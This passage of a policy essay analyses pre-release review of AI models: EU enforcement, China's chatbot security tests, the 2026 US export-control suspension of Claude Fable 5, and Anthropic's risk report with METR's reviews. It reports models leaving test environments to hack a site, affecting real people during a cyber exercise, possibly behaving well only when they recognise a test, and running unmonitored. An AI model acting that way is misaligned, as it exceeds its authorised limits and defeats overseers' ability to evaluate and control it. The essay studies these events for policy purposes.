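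The Commission prefers to begin with private discussions, but events soon led it to take formal steps. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had reached outside their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. By late November, Uuk (2026) reports in *The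 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

A recall order resembles a ban imposed by officials, because the Commission doesn't need to persuade a judge first. The developer can sue in the EU's courts, but under the EU treaties the order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judges suspend it. A company could therefore lose months of sales before winning. A recall also would not reach open weights that people had already downloaded.

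The Commission's power also depends on how many staff it has. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 people. The drafters of the code had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100. Under the AI Act, a shortage of staff means that some reports may get little scrutiny, whereas under a licensing law it would delay every release.

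### Testing a chatbot in China

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures took effect on 15 August and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They exempt research and internal use. Because they regulate services, they do not clearly cover a company that only publishes model weights for users abroad.

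Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An April 2023 draft would have required both from every public service. The final text is narrower, but a general chatbot can plainly influence opinion, so in practice it still has to complete both.

The company carries out the assessment and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with material such as its test questions and list of forbidden keywords. Officials then test the model themselves, and the national office makes the final decision. The process is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on file, but it works as a licence because a company normally can't offer a chatbot to the public until the service is on the register. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company had failed its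 first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed after months of adjustments.

The Cyberspace Administration's register listed 302 services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Companies that build an application on a registered model can use a simpler procedure with their local office. The numbers show that a large AI industry can develop under an approval requirement, but not how many services companies delayed, changed or abandoned.

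The test comes from a technical document of February 2024, Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service. A national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets these minimums for the company's own questions:

| Type of question | Questions in the bank | Random sample | Result needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions on all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
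| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The document lists 31 risks. The first eight are listed as violations of "core socialist values", and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image, and promoting separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. The next nine are kinds of discrimination, and the remaining 14 include breaches of business ethics, violations of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The general question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. A company must also reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

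The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and national heroes. A developer therefore cannot pass by training the model to refuse every political question, because the model has to discuss some politics and give acceptable answers. English licensers also protected the government from criticism, but mainly by striking out what an author had written. The Chinese test goes further because it influences what the model will write in millions of later conversations.

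Passing the test would be poor evidence that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe. A model that answers one in twenty forbidden questions passes the refusal test. An occasional lapse on political remarks may not matter much to the authorities. But if each attempt to get instructions for a weapon has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no question bank or pass rate for these dangers.

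On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement was a plan for legislation, so it did not change what companies must file under the 2023 measures.

### Whether safety review spreads to opinions

The EU and Chinese rules differ most in whose consent a company needs before release.

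| What the company wants to release | What it has to state | Whose consent it needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring software in the EU, from December 2027 | That the system meets the Act's requirements | Nobody's |
| A biometric system in the EU that doesn't fully follow a standard, from December 2027 | The same | A notified body's |
| A frontier model in the EU | Why the risks are acceptable | Nobody's, though the Commission can act later |
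| A public chatbot in China | That the service has passed the security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration's, in practice |

China's Cyberspace Administration already policed online speech before the 2023 measures, which required services to uphold core socialist values from the start, so political control didn't spread into the Chinese system from a safety test. Critics of licensing infer from China that any government with the power to approve models will eventually use it to control opinions. The Chinese case shows that a government can use pre-release testing for this purpose, but it is weak evidence about whether a government that begins by testing for weapons and cyberattack risks will later do the same.

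The EU's rules are a better test of the critics' prediction, and they give it some support. Every signatory to the code of practice must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and "harmful manipulation", which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion. A model that could do this might endanger an election, but to assess that risk, someone has to decide which persuasion is harmful. That is much closer to judging opinions than checking whether a model can design a pathogen is. Under the code, developers looking for other systemic risks should also consider examples such as "hateful, radicalising, or false content". The same list includes risks to freedom of expression, so they should consider the danger of restricting too much as well.

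The Omnibus extended the AI Act to more kinds of content less than two years after the Act entered into force. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing either. Lawmakers acknowledged that the bans interfere with freedom of expression, but argued that they were narrow enough to be justified. Few people would call this censorship of opinions, but it shows that a legislature can quickly add new kinds of content to an AI safety law, though here it did so by a public vote and with a detailed definition.

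Supporters of licensing reply that a statute can confine the test to physical harm. SB 1047's definition of critical harm came close to this. A licensing law could name the dangerous abilities, forbid the agency to consider the viewpoints in a model's output, and let developers challenge the agency's decisions in court. If the agency rejected a model because of its answers about immigration, the developer should win.

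The wording would have to be narrow, because officials can connect many opinions to physical harm. False claims about vaccines can lead to deaths, and so can a speech that starts a riot. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by excluding information that people could easily find elsewhere. A legislature could also limit the rule to models that give substantial technical help with a specific kind of attack. This would leave out manipulation, fraud and discrimination, so other laws would have to deal with them after they happen.

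The agency must also not be able to widen its own powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use a delegated act to move most of the listed uses from self-assessment to outside assessment. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This may be convenient when technology changes quickly, but developers would have much weaker protection under a licensing law that let an agency add new dangers to its list this way.

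A precise statute offers the least protection against unwritten pressure. A developer waiting for approval might make its model more flattering to the government without any official asking it to, just as software vendors kept quiet about export controls in the 1990s. The EU's reporting system reduces this danger because developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, although a developer that fears a recall still has a reason to please the Commission.

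## The 2026 US review of frontier models and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

No American statute requires developers to get federal permission before releasing a model. But in 2026 the Trump administration decided who could use several of the most capable models, first by refusing a request from Anthropic, then by sending the company a letter about exports, and finally by asking OpenAI for voluntary cooperation.

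### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive use in a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to add more companies, the White House said no. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Anthropic complied, although it was unclear what legal power the White House had to stop it. The European Union had been pressing for access for its own firms, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether the White House was worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans.

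At about the same time, the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering vetting models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models, though nothing had yet depended on the results. In May the White House dropped a draft order that included a 90-day review. Accounts differ on whether the review would have been compulsory.

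President Trump signed a milder order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model.

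All of this is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and notes that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

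That disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It covers only the powers in its own section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already had by law. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer could not rely on the disclaimer if an agency used some other power to stop a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

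Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was intended for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was intended for a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to immediately block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

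The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal instrument, an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use one to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Fable case was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

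The export rules fit the case badly. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what the military intelligence use was. Commerce also cited a statute that permits temporary controls on emerging technology.

Even if the models were controlled technology, using one may not be an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers without seeing the weights. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

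The government's best reply is that a foreign company with enough access could copy some of the technology through distillation, without ever seeing the technology itself. Distillation means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing this to object code. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

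Rozenshtein saw another possible basis for the letter in the rules' definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which the two sides disputed. He thought the legal authority plausible, though he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, apparently because members doubted that existing law covered it.

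### How the controls ended

The letter cited national security as the reason but gave no details. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said on the day of the letter that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement left users with a somewhat less useful model.

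Mythos 5 came back first, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to a list of approved organisations or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He found that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

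The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for joint research.

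Some of this continued what Anthropic already did. But Anthropic made promises about its next model to get the suspension of its current one lifted, and so accepted a rule for that next model, even if nobody has written the rule down.

The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed standard for how serious a weakness has to be before a government should act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a weakness on four points:

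- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

The first point matters most when deciding whether to suspend a model, because a suspension protects nobody if attackers can get the same thing elsewhere. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would have scored low on this point.

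### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both Altman and Axios, and argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer.

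OpenAI may have been willing to cooperate anyway, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it. But the company made its decision two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios reported that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

| Model | What the government did | Legal power it cited | How long it held the model back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, spring | Refused to let Anthropic add more companies | None known | No date set |
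| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign nationals | Export controls | 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | The same | Export controls | 14 days for approved organisations, 18 for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with approved partners | None known | 12 days, for the public |

The Mythos and GPT-5.6 decisions left each developer with no order that a judge could strike down. Each company had agreed to a request, which was, at least on paper, its own choice.

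### The framework nobody has published

The order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Part of the White House's vetting plan leaked, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would not apply to open models. This exempts the releases that are hardest to undo, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users within hours. The exemption may make practical sense if the open models that matter either come from China, whose developers would not volunteer for an American review, or are too weak to meet the NSA's threshold. Without the plan's text,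 outsiders cannot tell whether officials reasoned this way.

By September, groups on the left and the right were asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it, but that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that hopes to build a frontier model therefore can't find out what tests it will face, although its biggest competitors can.

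Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, asked for the records on 7 August and sued four parts of the government on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the group wants frontier models to undergo rigorous testing, but objects that the executive is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

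On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages and dated 31 July. The government identified another seven-page document, a draft executive order from 24 May, as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 records, all but one of them emails, were notices to AI companies about which partners could use a covered model before its release. The government's grounds for refusal included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice.

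The earliest message about partners in the index is from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so they were approving customers before they had settled the rules for doing so. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret. Conner lists other things outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

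### The government's case

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the suspension. In his account, as Rozenshtein summarises it, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Officials turned to export controls, he said, only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the weakness could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

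If that account is right, the government tried the gentler option first. It also had a reason to hurry that film censors never had. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, a serious flaw in the safeguards would have given the public access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials could not safely spend months on a public rule while attackers looked for the flaw. According to reports, all from anonymous sources, officials feared that a group linked to China might use it.

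The mistake, if it was one, was also easy to undo. Users lost the model for less than three weeks, and it returned with a filter that Anthropic had not planned to build. This is the best argument for acting first when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it supports a short suspension better than one without an end date.

Anthropic disputed the facts. It said that government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a way to remove them broadly. It also said that weaker models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic argued that if a weakness of this size justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that can't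 be bypassed.

Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew more. CEPA, a think tank on European and American security, argues that effective export controls rest on risk assessments backed by evidence, and that if intelligence agencies had such evidence, the government should have released some of it.

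### What the critics object to

The digital rights group EFF, which supported the challenges to export controls on encryption in the 1990s, says that the government singled out a company it was already fighting, while other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary review. This objection is more persuasive than EFF's argument that code is still speech and that people need access to the best software tools to express themselves. People who used Fable 5 were not receiving code, and the appeals court withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein*, on which the claim that code is speech mainly relies.

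That fight began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that a federal court in California held that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law. After the export letter, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated and said it proved the Pentagon right.

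This makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion, but the GPT-5.6 preview is some evidence against it, because officials also held back that model even though OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. They were gentler with OpenAI, making a request before launch, whereas they ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 after it had launched. Without a published standard, nobody can tell whether officials treated the two cases differently because of the models or because of the companies.

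The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to the choice of export controls. These normally prevent a particular use, such as developing a weapon, but this order took a working service away from a whole class of people. The bureau also negotiated the settlement in private, although it often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, so the next company has no guidance.

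The left-leaning Center for American Progress admits that another administration might have acted in the same way against Mythos, perhaps legitimately, but it objects to the lack of limits. It suggests that, under secret rules, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done so, but nobody can check because the government is withholding the list of partners. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes much the same complaint.

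### The suspension under the *Freedman* safeguards

Courts haven't decided whether an AI model is speech, so it is unclear whether the *Freedman* safeguards apply. The government could also argue that it restricted only foreigners, and that Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. But the encryption rules in *Bernstein* were also aimed at foreigners, and Judge Fletcher still applied the safeguards, though in the opinion that the court withdrew.

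The restraint may also not have been *prior*, since Fable 5 had already been available for three days. But a model produces new text in response to every request, so suspending it is more like the order in *Near*, which covered future issues of a newspaper, than like withdrawing a book.

If the three safeguards apply, the suspension fails all of them. Anthropic, rather than the government, bore the burden of proof, because Commerce gave the company no specific reasons in writing and required it to satisfy the department before offering the model again. Lutnick's statement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 describes the role of a licenser.

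The letter also had no end date, so Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would wait only eighteen days rather than a year.

Finally, the government never asked a court to rule. Export control law also exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, although people can still bring constitutional claims. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to order. Anthropic chose to negotiate, perhaps because it had too much at stake to fight, unlike the cinema owners Brennan described, who had too little at stake to challenge a censor. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the government could have obstructed the share sale.

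The suspension would probably fail even the more lenient test from the Chicago parks case, since Commerce had published no clear standard and gave no written explanation. *The Progressive* had more protection in 1979, when the government had to present its evidence to a judge.

*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a speechmap essay written with Fable 5's help, considers the new filter more important than the suspension. It argues that a government department has now privately negotiated what a frontier model will refuse to answer, with "no rulemaking, no published standard, and no mechanism for review". The negotiation concerned software security, which is far from the political questions in China's tests. However, the same kind of negotiation could produce a filter that blocked discussion of a politician, and users would see only that the model had declined to answer.

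### Orderly rules or no such power

Mowshowitz thinks that opponents of AI regulation brought this on themselves. He argues that for years even proposals to lay the groundwork for reviewing frontier models met such hostility that nobody did it, so officials improvised when they realised what Mythos could do. He supports formal review of the leading companies' largest models if the rules are hard to abuse, but he predicted before the Fable 5 letter that the administration would not design such a review well. He concedes that earlier proposals may have come too soon, but says that a government can only act too early or too late when a technology improves exponentially.

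Others drew the opposite lesson. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, said that the power to approve models in advance would be "ripe for abuse no matter the administration", and expected it to slow launches and raise barriers for new companies. The policy analyst Neil Chilson thought the refusal over Mythos did little harm in itself, but warned that informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be even worse than formal regulation. On this view, the summer showed how officials use the power to stop a release, and a law would only make that power permanent.

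Both sides predicted the arbitrary decisions, so the decisions alone can't settle the argument. The argument depends more on whether the government would keep its informal power over releases if Congress refused to grant it formal power. The events of 2026 suggest that it would. The administration held back several models even though Congress had passed no licensing law and the president had expressly disclaimed one. Jessica Tillipman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that the government may not need a law, because companies that want federal contracts have good reason to accept its tests. Opponents of licensing would therefore have to defeat any licensing bill and also pass legislation to limit export controls and the use of contracts as leverage.

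Mowshowitz's explanation also overlooks that an orderly process would have helped Anthropic only if officials had to use it. The executive order set up a fairly orderly voluntary review on 2 June, and Commerce bypassed it ten days later using a power that the order had left untouched. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, asked on the day of Commerce's letter for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could create such a process and still fail in the same way if it left Commerce free to act by letter.

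The Center for American Progress comes closest to dealing with this. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but to require the government to disclose any restriction and allow a court challenge, whatever legal authority it uses. Congress might also give itself the power to overturn the decision. Several bills introduced in 2026 would let the government block models, with different limits.

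Even that would not fully cover a case like GPT-5.6, in which officials only asked. A court can't easily review a request that a company accepted, and banning all requests would stop useful warnings about real dangers. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because OpenAI and Altman chose to mention it. Congress could at least require officials to publish each request and their reasons once secrecy was no longer necessary.

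## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and what a safety claim can show

Officials never published their evidence in the dispute over Fable 5, so outsiders could not judge the government's case. Anthropic has published far more about its own models. In August 2026 it released a 186-page report arguing that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR, the model evaluation group, later reviewed parts of it. No agency had to approve the report and no release was delayed for it, but it gives a good idea of what a developer could honestly certify.

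### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It deals with chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For instance, it might hide a flaw in software it writes for the company or deliberately do poor work on safety research.

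Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had described the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" before the August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims:

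| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Models have strong covert capabilities, such as working against their developer unnoticed | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| A model is severely misaligned in everything it does, and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations | Low |
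| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does | Somewhat likely |
| The report considers enough of the ways things could go wrong | Yes |
| Risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model | Low |

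Anthropic was therefore least confident in its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment, and relied mostly on that kind being very unlikely. It gave four reasons. Its earlier models had not turned out to be misaligned in this way, its researchers had learned from deliberately training misaligned models, it had examined how it trained the current models, and it had tested their behaviour. Anthropic thought that each reason alone made severe hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they made it "very unlikely".

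Whether they add up to that depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three checks would each miss a misaligned model half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If they all fail whenever a model is good at hiding its aims, they miss it half the time, the same as a single check.

The safeguards include monitors that look through the records of what models have done, reviews of changes to code, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. (Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment.)

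### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". The three METR researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its account against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut parts of it but did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

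The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. Once a model is capable of carrying out a catastrophe, it is safe only if it has good aims or somebody can stop it. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

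METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's previous report said about automated research. That report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A certificate signed before release could not have included much of this evidence.

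*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as the company chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. This is a good reason not to let a developer choose its own examiner under a licensing law, though METR's blunt verdict in October is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes.

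### If the report had been a legal certificate

METR's overall verdict would have posed little legal risk to Anthropic under a law like SB 53, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, because the reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion. If a licensing law had required Anthropic to prove Mythos 5 safe, the same review would probably have defeated its application and kept the model off the market, because the reviewers found the proof inadequate even though they thought the risk was low.

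If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, its safety certificate has to expire when those abilities increase. METR's agreement about the July models is weak evidence about a model that Anthropic trains the following January, even if the company keeps every safeguard. A law could make the certificate lapse with each significantly more capable model, but it would then need a reliable measure of capability, which is becoming hard to get.

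The doubt about Anthropic's methods would matter most to a regulator because it concerns the share of dangerous models that a review catches, and the calculation of the two errors depended mainly on that share. In an invented example, one model in ten is high-risk and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the low-risk ones. If they also approve half of the high-risk ones, the chance that an approved model is high-risk falls only from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. If they approve just a tenth of the high-risk ones, it falls to about 1.2 per cent. A regulator therefore learns little from an approval if the method behind it usually gives the same answer for safe and dangerous models.

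Because some examples were withheld, a customer who read only the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring, and a court might find such a certificate misleading. The EU's code of practice avoids this by giving the AI Office nearly unredacted reports, though the public then has to trust the office.

Giving the reviewer more access does not remove the difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable safety concern and also a commercial one. METR had at least secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its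 findings depended on them. A certification law could make that right a minimum for reviewers.

### What tests can and cannot establish

METR's tests of Mythos 5 before its release show why it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the upper limit of its abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

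Tests can also miss rare behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Behaviour this frequent is easy to find, since even ten runs would have caught it about nine times in ten. But if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 test runs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the model would misbehave about 100 times in its first million real tasks.

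A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Newer Claude models did better when the researchers repeated this kind of exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why. The models could have been better trained, or they could have realised they were being evaluated. Only better training would be a reason to trust them more outside the laboratory. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about the alignment tests of an earlier model, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. Test recognition could also make several of Anthropic's checks fail together, which is when having many checks helps least.

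Finally, results can go out of date. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report describes. Developers can change a model much faster than that, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a new filter three weeks after launch. Conclusions can also change in hindsight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

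### Certifying care instead of safety

Supporters of attestation can reply that nobody should ask for proof of zero risk. An auditor who signs a company's accounts doesn't promise that no employee has stolen anything. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. A developer could certify that it ran certain tests, monitored its models and fixed the problems it found. Outsiders can check such statements, and a law requiring them would be easier to defend in an American court.

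But a company can be wrong about its own procedures. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its filters against chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed at the time. An officer who certified during those months that the filter was working would have signed a false statement in good faith. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses from the August report, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

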